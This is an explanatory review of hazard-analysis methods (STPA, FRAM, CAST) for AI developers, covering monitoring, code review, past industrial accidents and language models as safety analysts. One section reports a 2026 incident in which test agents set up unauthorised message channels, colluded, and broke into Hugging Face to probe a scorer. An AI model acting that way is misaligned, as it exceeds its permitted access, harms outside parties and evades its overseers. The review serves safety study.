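The analysis has some gaps. The sixth hazard, work that moves too fast for its overseers, best describes the late shutdown, but the table doesn't link the two. A company that prioritised this hazard and followed the links would find only two unsafe actions, both by the agent, and would miss the safety team's delay. The analysts also list no command that lasts too long or stops too soon. Yet one command replaces the agent's output with that of a more trusted model, and the safety team could easily stop it before they had finished investigating. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would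 identify more unsafe control actions.

This control structure also leaves out executives, the board and regulators, which is a more important omission for a study of an organisation. Some of the 35 general scenarios describe organisational pressure, such as a controller who knows the safe action but would be worse off for taking it. But the analysts can't trace that pressure to a particular executive's decision, because the control structure includes no executives.

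### How ordinary work can weaken safeguards

FRAM, developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from activities instead of controllers. An analyst describes each activity by up to six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and when it must happen. Two activities are coupled if the output of one provides any of the other five aspects of the second. For example, a monitoring team's risk score can help a reviewer decide whether to accept new code. The analyst then asks what would happen if several activities were only just acceptable at the same time. A vague instruction, a quick review and a late warning may each be normal, but together they could let dangerous code through.

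Carlucci and colleagues model six activities. Four are everyday work: a developer directs an agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks accept or reject the code, and a monitoring team examines what the agent did. The other two, setting policies and providing computing infrastructure, are background activities. They derived four patterns from this model.

The same policies shape the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring. Over several months, managers grant exceptions, staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all are made under pressure to work faster, so safeguards that should back each other up weaken at the same time.

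Papapanagiotou and colleagues, engineers at Google, expect something similar. They write that organisations are aiming for up to four times as much output from AI-assisted programming, and that reviewing this volume line by line leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. For example, a reviewer with ten hours a week for 40 code changes has 15 minutes for each, but would have less than four if the number of changes quadrupled. The engineers propose that people review designs and policies instead, before agents write the code.

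A company may replace its model overnight while its monitoring still reflects how the previous model behaved. Its safeguards are then out of date, with no gradual decline for anyone to notice.

**The agent's work becomes the standard.** An agent reads the company's existing code before writing more. As its own code, tests and documentation accumulate, staff and automated checks increasingly use them as the baseline for what is normal. If the agent consistently overlooks some kind of problem, the tests may come to miss it too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend keeping the agent that writes code strictly separate from the one that writes the tests or reviews the code. This should help, but two copies of the same model could still overlook the same problems.

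**The agent's explanation influences the review.** Reviewers receive the explanation along with the code, so they may check only whether the code does what the agent intended, not whether the intention was sensible. More time wouldn't necessarily solve this. A company could measure the effect by planting flawed code, hiding the explanation from a random half of the reviewers, and comparing how many flaws each group catches.

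STPA and FRAM differ less than Carlucci and colleagues conclude. In their view, STPA finds gaps in a control structure's design, while FRAM finds ways that even a well-designed structure can degrade. But their STPA hazards already include outdated safeguards and models that influence their own tests, and their loss scenarios include staff who trust an agent too much or have grown used to warning signs. Gradual erosion is also central to Leveson's account of accidents.

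FRAM's clearest addition is that several safeguards can drift for the same reason. An STPA analyst considers commands one at a time, and could record four tolerable weaknesses without noticing their common source. But this STPA's control structure omits the person or team that sets the policies. If it had included them, the analysts would have seen that person or team's commands reaching all the affected safeguards, and the common source would have been easier to spot. The study therefore shows that this small STPA needed a supplement, but it is weaker evidence about what STPA in general would miss.

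FRAM also fits the subject imperfectly. It normally assumes that technology varies little, which is false of AI agents, so Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption. More seriously, Hollnagel's method depends on observing how people actually work, and they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. Their four patterns are plausible hypotheses, but they haven't confirmed that any occurs at a real company. They discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the precautions they had assumed and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

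The paper also includes no fault tree of the same company. It rejects tree-based methods for theoretical reasons, so nobody knows which of these dangers a good fault tree analyst would have found. Its main comparison is with tests of the model alone, and it concludes that such tests would have revealed none of its findings. This is true, but those tests weren't designed to examine managers or reviewers, so it is easy to find problems they would miss.

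### Disclosing how safeguards work in practice

A developer could close many of the gaps that STECA revealed by publishing who owns each task. Testing the FRAM patterns would take data collected over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies regularly report:

- how much of their agents' activity they monitor
- how long it takes to intervene after an alert
- how much code agents produce compared with reviewers' capacity
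- how good a sample of the reviews was
- how many exceptions to the rules are in force, and how old they are.

Because some of these figures could help an attacker, the proposal is to publish only totals or redacted figures and to give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

The full data matter because averages can hide the dangerous cases. If a company responds to 99 alerts in five minutes each and to one in ten hours, its average response time is about 11 minutes. The public report would look good even if the slow response allowed serious harm. Publishing the longest delay as well as the average would help.

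Alert totals are also hard to interpret. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts about its internal coding agents over five months, or roughly 200 a month. If the monthly figure fell to 100, the agents might be behaving better, or staff might have removed the rules that produced the alerts. An auditor could tell which by planting known problems and checking whether they still trigger alerts.

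Surveys can supply some of the missing information about responsibilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, includes a company survey with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and three on internal deployment. But even an honest answer describes only one moment, so it would not show whether reviewers had less time for each change than they had six months earlier.

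### Connecting STPA to safety frameworks

Mylius examined how STPA could fit with the processes frontier developers already have for managing risk. In 2025 the developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying dangers, but described no systematic method. Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI research agent inside a company. The analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit, though the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive.

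Mylius lists more than a dozen ways that STPA results could inform a developer's other safety work. The table shows four of them, with invented examples from the chatbot company.

| Safety process | What STPA could contribute | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations, which test what a model can do | Abilities that would defeat a control | Test whether the model can recognise which chats the dashboard will sample |
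| Capability thresholds, at which a company promises stronger safeguards | Points at which existing controls stop being enough | Stop relying on the dashboard alone once a model can recognise sampled chats |
| Safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough | Scenarios that the argument must address | Show from rehearsals that a rollback reaches every server in time |
| Emergency plan | Commands that must work in a crisis, and who gives them | Let the safety team start a rollback if the release manager doesn't respond |

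Evaluation results show the people in charge what a model can do, which should correct their process models. Analysts can use incident reports to check whether their scenarios were realistic. In an emergency, managers who have never worked on the system could use the control structure to see who can stop it. Mylius also suggests giving loss scenarios to governments, which could use them to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident.

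The link to safety cases is the most developed. The safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. The company supports this claim by arguing that it has prevented each loss, which it supports in turn by arguing that it has prevented each hazard. The argument continues through the control actions, the ways they could be unsafe and the scenarios that could lead to this, until it reaches evidence that a safeguard works. If a rehearsal later shows that the rollback takes too long, the company can trace the argument upwards to see which claims no longer hold.

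Mylius believes this structure can build confidence that a safety case hasn't missed any causes. Like the STPA itself, it covers only the losses the company has listed, but an outside reviewer could spot a missing loss more easily because the list comes near the top.

### Objections from developers

One objection is that STPA is too slow for companies that release models every few months. Mylius answers that a company can begin with the hazards it considers most serious, just as safety frameworks concentrate on dangers that could do enormous damage. The analysts would still need a detailed control structure, but in step 3 they would pursue only the unsafe control actions that could lead to those hazards. This saves time but leaves the choice of hazards to the people whose blind spots the analysis should reveal.

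Mylius argues that the effort spent on an analysis should be proportionate to the possible harm, and that fixing a flaw early is usually much cheaper than fixing it after release. Companies could also reduce the cost by reusing parts of an analysis for other products, and by sharing definitions and control structures through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. However, a company that copies another's diagram may also copy its omissions.

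Mylius expects that someone already working in system safety could learn enough STPA for a trial within a few weeks. Google's experience suggests that beginners would find this harder. Holthaus reports that choosing the right level of detail for a control structure was a major challenge in a two-day workshop. The seven participants in the first class each had a completely different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. A frontier developer would probably do better to train a few people on one system, with help from an experienced analyst.

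Some critics may object that STPA is subjective because it doesn't produce probabilities, but Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide to severe events that have never happened. Carlucci and colleagues agree that probabilities for a catastrophic loss of control would be unreliable. They don't rank their findings, leaving that to people inside a company, who can see how often alerts and incidents occur.

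### Trying it inside a company

Mylius proposes a small pilot before any developer adopts STPA widely. One or two people would choose a threat that worries the company, learn the method, and interview colleagues who know how the system really works. They would list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios and compare them with the dangers the company had already identified. They would assess the impact of any new danger, develop safeguards, and repeat the analysis to check whether these were enough. They would also record the time they spent.

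Such a pilot would be cheap and would provide the inside information that the published studies lack. But the company would judge it partly by how many new scenarios it found, so a second pair of people should use fault trees to rule out the possibility that the new scenarios came from a fresh look rather than from STPA. The company should also count the dangers that its existing process found and STPA missed.

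There seems to be no published STPA of frontier-model risks in which a developer analysed its own operations using real data. Google comes closest, because it develops frontier models and has used STPA on its own systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss, writing for USENIX, report that the company found hundreds of scenarios, with some engineer-weeks of work per analysis, and fixed problems before they caused outages. This shows that a large AI company can use the method on complicated software with a manageable amount of work. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't report how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage.

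Falzone and Treynor Sloss also describe a 2021 outage, apparently the one in which an unsafe action was pending for 30 days while no engineer watched the indicators. A program had calculated a cut to a critical service's computing quota from an incorrectly low figure for the service's needs. Google had built in the delay so that somebody could intervene. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say the incorrect figure quickly stood out as a scenario in an STPA, but they don't make clear whether the analysis came before the outage.

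The Google analysis closest to a study of an organisation concerns the programme that selected training materials on generative AI. *STPA for program management* describes a control structure with the company's leaders above the team that ran the programme and representatives of other divisions below it. The analysis revealed that the divisions participated inconsistently, which the team addressed by sending leaders better status reports and getting stronger support from them. It also suggested ways to get more useful feedback on the materials. The method can therefore help with relationships between managers and teams, though the people who reported this success did the analysis themselves, and the programme's failures would be much less dangerous than those of a safety team.

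Google's public list of its work with STAMP covers errors in Google Maps, software systems and the training of engineers, but no frontier model. *The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) names Google Maps, Google Cloud and the self-driving car company Waymo as users of STPA. It also proposes testing the results of STPA before release by deliberately creating, in a controlled environment, the conditions for a critical unsafe control action, such as a command that comes too late. A frontier developer could test the late shutdown this way, by delaying an alert about a harmless planted change and measuring how far the change spreads before the safety team stops the agent.

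## Investigations of accidents that have happened

An STPA of a frontier developer identifies dangers that may never occur. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the STAMP method for finding out why controls didn't prevent an accident that has happened. It uses the same control structures and four forms of unsafe control action as STPA, but the analyst examines only the controls that bear on the accident.

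### How CAST differs from a search for a root cause

A root cause is usually an event in the chain whose removal would have prevented the accident. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson objects that investigators work backwards only until they reach an event they are willing to call the root cause. They often stop at an operator, because the causes of a person's decision are hard to trace. The company may then punish the operator without fixing whatever led to the mistake.

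CAST investigators name the hazards and safety constraints, then draw the control structure as it was at the time. They list the events leading up to the loss, mainly to find questions to ask. Then they work up through the control structure, starting with the machinery.

1. At the physical level, they ask what failed, which working parts interacted dangerously, and why the safety equipment didn't prevent the loss.
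2. For each controller above that, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did or left undone, and why.
3. Across the whole structure, they look at safety culture, records of earlier incidents, communication between controllers, and changes over time.
4. They write recommendations, many of which supply missing feedback.

The "why" in the second step is the hardest part. Phrases such as "she should have noticed" are a sign of hindsight bias, the habit of judging a decision by an outcome nobody knew at the time. Leveson tells investigators to assume that people almost never do what they expect will cause an accident, and to ask why the action made sense to the person who took it, leaving blame to the courts.

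### The explosion at Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, staff at Shell's Moerdijk plant were restarting a unit after replacing the catalyst pellets in its two reactors. They were warming it with ethylbenzene when one reactor exploded. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and the pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people.

At the physical level, the ethylbenzene had to keep the pellets wet to carry heat away. Too little nitrogen was flowing to spread the liquid evenly, and in the last hour the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor twice fell almost to zero. In the dry patches, ethylbenzene reacted with a barium compound in the catalyst and heated the pellets. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect these hotspots. The heat then set off a reaction with copper oxide, which released gas.

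Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. An automatic system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. The system and the pressure relief devices both worked as designed, but closing the line also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the designers of the relief devices had allowed for.

The operators increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. Someone looking for a root cause could have stopped there. But the operators had no training in starting up the plant. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Engineers had configured the plant's control computer for normal production, and it gave the operators little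 help and did not stop the process when it became dangerous. The written instructions left out the nitrogen flow because neither the operators nor the designers thought it was critical.

The managers' part in the accident mainly concerns the catalyst, which nobody had retested after its composition changed. Everyone therefore still believed that ethylbenzene could not react with it. According to Leveson's 2026 paper, the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion. The hazard analysts at Moerdijk may never have received this information, or they may have thought it didn't apply to their plant. The official report doesn't establish which, and the remedy depends on the answer. Leveson suggests that a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have served as a leading indicator.

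The Dutch regulators overseeing Shell relied on operators of dangerous plants to identify their own shortcomings, partly because the regulators lacked resources. Inspectors visited once a year, looked at documents and made a few spot checks. They did not penalise Shell for behaviour they could have treated as violations, and either did not notice or did not react when the company departed from its own safety management system.

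Leveson prepared the original analysis for a European exercise comparing methods of accident investigation. She had only the Dutch Safety Board's published report, so she inferred much of the control structure and wrote that her version almost certainly did not match Shell's. Her analysis therefore organised facts that the Board had already found without CAST, which suggests that good investigators can identify organisational causes using other methods. It added dozens of unanswered questions, such as why nobody had designed the control computer to stop a dangerous start-up. If investigators had asked these questions in 2014, when they could still interview the people involved, readers could judge whether the answers were useful.

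### An algorithm that chose patients for extra care

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) analyses the health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for an extra-care programme with limited places. The paper examines four controllers.

| Controller | Part in the loss | Why |
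|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved an algorithm that predicted a poor substitute for medical need | Could not see how it worked; had no feedback on its results |
| Engineers | Chose the cost of care as that substitute | Knew little about the medical and social context; had no better measure; had no feedback on results |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | Predicted insurance claims instead of needs |
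| Doctors | Did not enrol some of the same patients | Trusted the algorithm, which made some decisions automatically; had a similar bias |

Doctors already had a large role in checking the algorithm's decisions. The hospitals automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to doctors for evaluation. Of 1,000 patients, 30 would be enrolled automatically and 420 referred. Walsh and Schulker conclude that human review helps only if the reviewers don't share the algorithm's bias. They recommend predicting a better measure of health, such as the number of chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results so that people can see how the algorithm treats different groups.

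A study of the patients' health had already revealed the disparity without CAST. CAST helped to explain why the administrators, engineers and doctors responsible had not noticed it. They all lacked information about how the algorithm performed in use.

The analysis handles the social side of the case less well. Its safety constraint is that the system must enrol high-risk patients. An algorithm that overlooked the same number of sick patients of each race would break this constraint just as badly, so the constraint doesn't capture what was unfair. The control structure also stops at the administrators, with no insurer, regulator or legislature that could act on Black patients' unequal access to care. The analysis treats that inequality as a background fact.

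Walsh and Schulker also reviewed 100 incidents from a public database and found that seven losses and 14 hazards covered them all. Injury and property damage were the most common losses, often because a moving machine came too close to something. In other incidents, people lost their freedom, income or benefits after a system wrongly imposed a penalty or withheld support. None of these losses or hazards is unique to AI, although their causes may be. An analyst starting an STPA could use this list to check for omissions. But Walsh and Schulker included only incidents with tangible harm or a near miss, so the list would be a poor guide to less tangible harms.

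### Organisational causes in past disasters

CAST's third step covers culture and pressure, which are hard to draw as boxes and arrows. Kroll and colleagues collected six patterns from earlier disasters and looked for them in AI.

| Pattern | Past example | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range for the space shuttle Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
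| Bad incentives | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion, which later sank | Companies release products quickly because they fear falling behind |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test exposed a weakness | Companies sideline research on harms |
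| Trust in safe parts | Chernobyl's components worked as their designers had imagined but interacted dangerously | Companies rely on filters and "guard" models |
| Passing responsibility down | Prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed someone | Companies make a user or contractor the "human in the loop" |

The 2018 Uber accident shows why CAST investigators look beyond the operator. The car's automated system failed to recognise someone with a bicycle, and the driver, who was supposed to take over when that happened, did not intervene. People who only supervise a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. An investigator using CAST would ask who designed the driver's job and what they believed about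 human attention.

All six patterns are plausible causes of accidents, but Kroll and colleagues chose their examples because they ended badly. Plenty of companies rush and reward growth for decades without a disaster. To find out how much these habits raise the risk, researchers would have to study similar organisations that had no accident. Most of the AI parallels also describe how companies behave, rather than accidents traced to that behaviour.

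Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as a part that a company can install. Appointing an official critic does little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. Before the Challenger launch, engineers repeatedly warned about the cold, but managers under pressure at NASA and its contractor approved the launch anyway. A control structure could show the same arrow from engineers to managers whether or not the managers listened. To find out whether they did, an analyst has to interview people or look at what happened to earlier warnings.

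### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human had directed them to do it. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). There seems to be no published CAST study of the incident, so any STAMP interpretation of it here is only an illustration.

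Several assumptions turned out to be false. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without access to the internet, but it gave them a shared internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used that service to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had also set 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved and that may have been impossible. These were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

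The agents were mistaken too. They believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it did not, and most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In STAMP terms, the agents acted on a wrong process model. An analyst who treats an agent as a controller therefore has a reason to ask what it believes about the test it is taking.

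Feedback was missing in some places and ineffective in others. OpenAI has software that reads its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so the version available in June might not have done so.

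People had also seen warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the test; on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't required |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident and starts repairs; the leaders in charge don't grasp the significance of the messages |
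| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier |

An investigator using CAST might write the decision of 27 June as an unsafe control action: responders do not stop the test while its agents are communicating through an unauthorised channel. The investigator would then ask what the responders thought the messages meant, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and what downsides stopping it would have had. OpenAI's technical report records the advice but not the reasons for it, and the company was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

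OpenAI's remedies suggest that responsibility had been unclear. Its new rules will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. (A month before the incident, Carlucci and colleagues had found that developers' public documents did not name who was responsible for pausing a model.) In June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

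OpenAI identified problems with assumptions, monitoring and authority without using CAST, so the incident is not evidence that investigators need the method. CAST would probably add the most by examining the levels above the responders. OpenAI reports that an internal safety group and a board committee oversaw the response, but it doesn't examine what either knew beforehand or whether deadlines influenced the decision to resume testing.

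METR's investigation could not fill this gap. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

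According to the news site The Decoder, METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations of such incidents. Investigators would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The interviews would matter most for CAST, because investigators can't learn from a transcript of an agent's work why a manager thought it was safe to continue.

The incident also complicates the view of Kroll and colleagues, who reject talk of risk "from AI" and say danger comes from how parts of a larger system interact. Much of what went wrong at OpenAI came from such interactions. But the agents searched for ways around the controls and found weaknesses nobody had known about, which the catalyst at Moerdijk could not do.

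### Hindsight and foresight

Asking why a decision made sense helps investigators avoid blaming people, but they still know the outcome. The sighting in late May looks like an obvious warning because everyone now knows what happened in July. Suppose that staff at a company report 50 strange episodes a year and one of them precedes a break-in. Investigators who start from the break-in will find that one report and ask why nobody acted on it. The staff had to decide how to respond to each of the 50 without knowing which one mattered, and stopping work each time might have been too expensive.

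Also, no accident could count as evidence against STAMP. Leveson writes that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent the loss, and this is true by definition. A defender can reasonably answer that STAMP is a way of finding good questions and doesn't need to be refutable. Its value then depends on whether those questions lead investigators to important facts they would otherwise miss, which an analysis written from somebody else's finished report can't show.

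A convincing explanation of an accident also doesn't show that an STPA would have predicted it. If analysts had studied the Moerdijk reactor before the catalyst changed, they would have had test results showing that ethylbenzene was harmless, so they could sensibly have dismissed the possibility of a runaway reaction during warming. At best, they would have recorded the test result as an assumption and made someone responsible for checking it whenever the supplier changed the catalyst. A HAZOP team considering "less flow" of nitrogen might have done the same.

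The fertiliser plant comparison was a fairer test than a CAST because its analysts did not know about the fire. Researchers could improve on it by collecting planning documents for, say, ten AI evaluations, only some of which later went wrong, and giving them to analysts who don't know which. If the analysts predicted equally serious trouble for all ten, finding the real cause of an accident on their lists would be little evidence that their analysis can predict accidents.

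## Whether different analysts, human or machine, get the same results

Most companies would pay for only one STPA of a system, so it matters how much the result depends on who does it. A method is *repeatable* if different analysts who apply it to the same system get the same results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* suggests testing this by having several people work independently and comparing the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios they identify, but it doesn't report such a test.

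### Where judgement enters

The four forms of unsafe control action are fixed, but analysts have to make choices almost everywhere else. Two competent teams studying the chatbot company could easily differ like this:

| Choice | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Serious harm from bad advice | The same, and leaked conversations |
| Boundary | The company | The company and the firm that runs its servers |
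| Controllers | Leaves out customer support | Includes customer support |
| Level of detail | One "roll back" command | Separate rollbacks for the app and the website |
| Scenarios | One for a dashboard that misses dangerous answers | One for each language it misses |

Some of these differences matter a lot. For example, Team A will probably never notice that complaints don't reach the release manager. Other differences mostly affect the totals. Splitting the rollback in two adds four questions to step 3, but both teams may find the same dangers, so the lengths of their lists are a poor measure of whether they agree.

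Teams can also disagree about whether a command is unsafe. Carlucci and colleagues count it as unsafe for a software engineer to shut down an AI agent that is working normally. Another team might consider such a shutdown only a waste of time and leave it off their list of unsafe commands.

The control structure is probably the main source of differences between analysts, because every later step depends on it. The paper on self-adaptive systems gives analysts a minimum set of causes to consider and a series of steps for drawing the control structure. Its researchers found that they often had to return to their source documents to check details as they followed the steps. They believe this makes the method more repeatable, but they were evaluating their own work.

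### Agreement between people

No published study seems to measure how well separate teams agree when each carries out a full STPA of the same system. Thomas, Birla and colleagues came closest in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (2021). They trained staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, randomly assigned them to groups of two to eight, and had them analyse two real nuclear systems without telling them about flaws that had already led to problems.

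Every group found real flaws, and teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results. But Thomas and colleagues give no figure for consistency, and groups can find the same known flaw while disagreeing about everything else. The groups could also ask an expert facilitator questions, which may have made their answers more alike. The regulator's own staff were more cautious, writing that the quality of an analysis depends on the team's competence and that they would need much more practice to learn how much it does.

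Better figures exist for CAST. Hulme and colleagues had 30 people, mostly new to CAST, analyse the 2018 Uber crash twice, four weeks apart. Participants received a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors, then matched each factor to one of 14 control or feedback links and classified the failure.

Hulme and colleagues compared the second analyses of ten experienced safety practitioners with one another, making 90 comparisons. One person's answers typically predicted 57% of another's, and the median Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.49. The researchers wanted a hit rate above 80%, but only 14 of the 90 comparisons reached that level when people matched factors to links, and only three did when they classified failures. On average, a participant's first analysis predicted only 54% of their own second, so differences in background can't explain all of the disagreement.

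CAST still had a higher coefficient than AcciMap (0.31) and AcciNet (0.34). Hulme and colleagues suggest that the ready-made control structure helped, and expect that people who had to draw their own would agree less. STPA analysts have to draw their own and also think of the causes. But the participants had only about six hours of training in three methods and worked alone, so an experienced team might be more consistent. When the same Australian researchers had people repeat an STPA, consistency was again only weak to moderate.

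A company could respond by paying for several analyses and combining them. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals did poorly with that method (Net-HARMS), but their pooled results were much better. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been real risks. However, Hulme and colleagues warn that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits.

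Combining several analysts' lists can catch more real dangers but also add more false ones. Suppose a system has 20 real dangers, and three analysts each have an independent 60% chance of finding any one of them. Together they should find about 19, compared with 12 for one analyst. If each also lists ten false dangers, the combined list could contain 30 false ones. Pooling is worthwhile if somebody has time to check about 50 entries.

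### Openness to inspection

In STPA's defence, its judgements are written down, so a reviewer can trace a requirement back to a loss and challenge any step on the way. There is some evidence that this kind of review works. At the end of the nuclear regulator's seminars, staff received a set of STPA results and identified common mistakes in them. Mylius wants AI developers to describe their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks, partly so that outsiders can better assess the companies' claims about risk.

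This openness is an advantage, but it doesn't make the method reliable. It helps people find errors in what the analysts wrote much more than it helps them find what the analysts left out. If Team A documents its work perfectly, a reviewer can see why each requirement exists, but nothing in the documents points to the missing customer support staff. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to know the company or see Team B's analysis.

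### Language models as analysts

Early work on automating STPA mostly explored how people and models could share the job. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse a car's automatic emergency braking in three ways. Experts either gave it brief instructions and let it do the whole analysis, took it through the steps, or exchanged messages with it and examined its answers at every step.

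Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built a free tool in which language models complete parts of an analysis (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). They tested it on real STPAs by engineers and researchers and report high accuracy. Matching an expert's analysis is a sensible first test, but a model could pass it while missing everything the expert missed.

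Chen and Fleming (2026) ran a larger experiment on a narrower task. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, they had versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen list control components, such as sensors and actuators, from 100 patents. They asked for the complete list up to four times, in different words, and merged the answers. The models found 65.6% of the correct components with one query and 92.1% with four. Merging also added more wrong entries, so the researchers asked further questions about each entry and kept it only if enough of the answers supported it.

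Chen and Fleming prove that omissions shrink exponentially as queries are added, but the proof assumes that the queries are independent. If each had an independent 65.6% chance of finding any component, four would find

1 − (1 − 0.656)⁴ = 98.6%.

They actually missed 7.9% of the components instead of 1.4%, so some components must be hard to find however the question is worded. An STPA analyst also has to notice things that no document mentions, such as the missing channel between customer support and the release manager.

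### An STPA of an STPA tool

A tool that writes safety analyses can be dangerous, for example if it invents a safety standard and an engineer believes the standard is real. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies STPA to this kind of tool. The controllers in the analysis include the language model, the software that checks its work and the engineer in charge. The dangers identified include a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

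They turned the results into a "constitution", a set of principles for the model's instructions. Twenty-one principles concern the analysis. For example, the model must consider all four forms of unsafe control action, make every constraint measurable and state what the analysis may have missed. The other eight concern the machinery around it:

- log every call to the model
- record the settings of each run
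- record the exact version of the model
- store coded fingerprints of the text by default, not the text itself
- record which constitution was in force
- compare findings by meaning when several models take part
- hold back a report until automatic checks have run
- treat the system description as untrusted.

The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. So that the tool doesn't rely on the model to be thorough, ordinary software then creates a slot for each form of each command. The model has to fill every slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

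Eight automatic checks, called validators, then look for faults such as vague wording, overconfidence, unrecognised safety standards and missing links. If they find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer overrides it and gives a written reason. The checks mostly concern form, so a statement such as "The release manager must roll back within nine days" could pass because it names a controller and sets a measurable limit, even though nine days is far too long.

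Tetteh and colleagues gave the model 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general list of principles about being helpful and harmless made almost no difference, and adding the other eight principles, which mainly govern the surrounding software, had almost no effect either. This is good evidence that specific instructions help, though the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules.

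In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analysed the tool with all 29 principles already in their instructions. A keyword search found 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others in their results. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models recovered the principles from the tool's design. This experiment is less convincing because the models could have copied the principles from their instructions, and several of the eight specify which unsafe control action to write down.

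In a fairer test, without any constitution, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together still covered six of the eight principles, and averaged 4.7 over three runs. Even when the models had the full constitution, the same search found none of the eight in their analyses of a car's brakes, an infusion pump and a drone. The principles therefore seem to reflect dangers of AI tools, but the perfect score overstates how well models can discover them unaided.

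### Agreement between runs and models

Given the same instructions, five models produced very different amounts of analysis for those three systems. GPT-4o averaged 45 entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. The software creates four slots per command, so these averages imply about 11 commands for GPT-4o and 46 for Sonnet 4. The models therefore differed mainly in how they drew the control structure, even though users give the tool a list of candidate commands.

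Each model was fairly consistent from run to run, but the models differed from each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly 72 entries for the drone's landing system on each of three runs, while Sonnet 4 averaged 212. An engineer therefore can't use consistency between runs to decide which model's analysis to trust.

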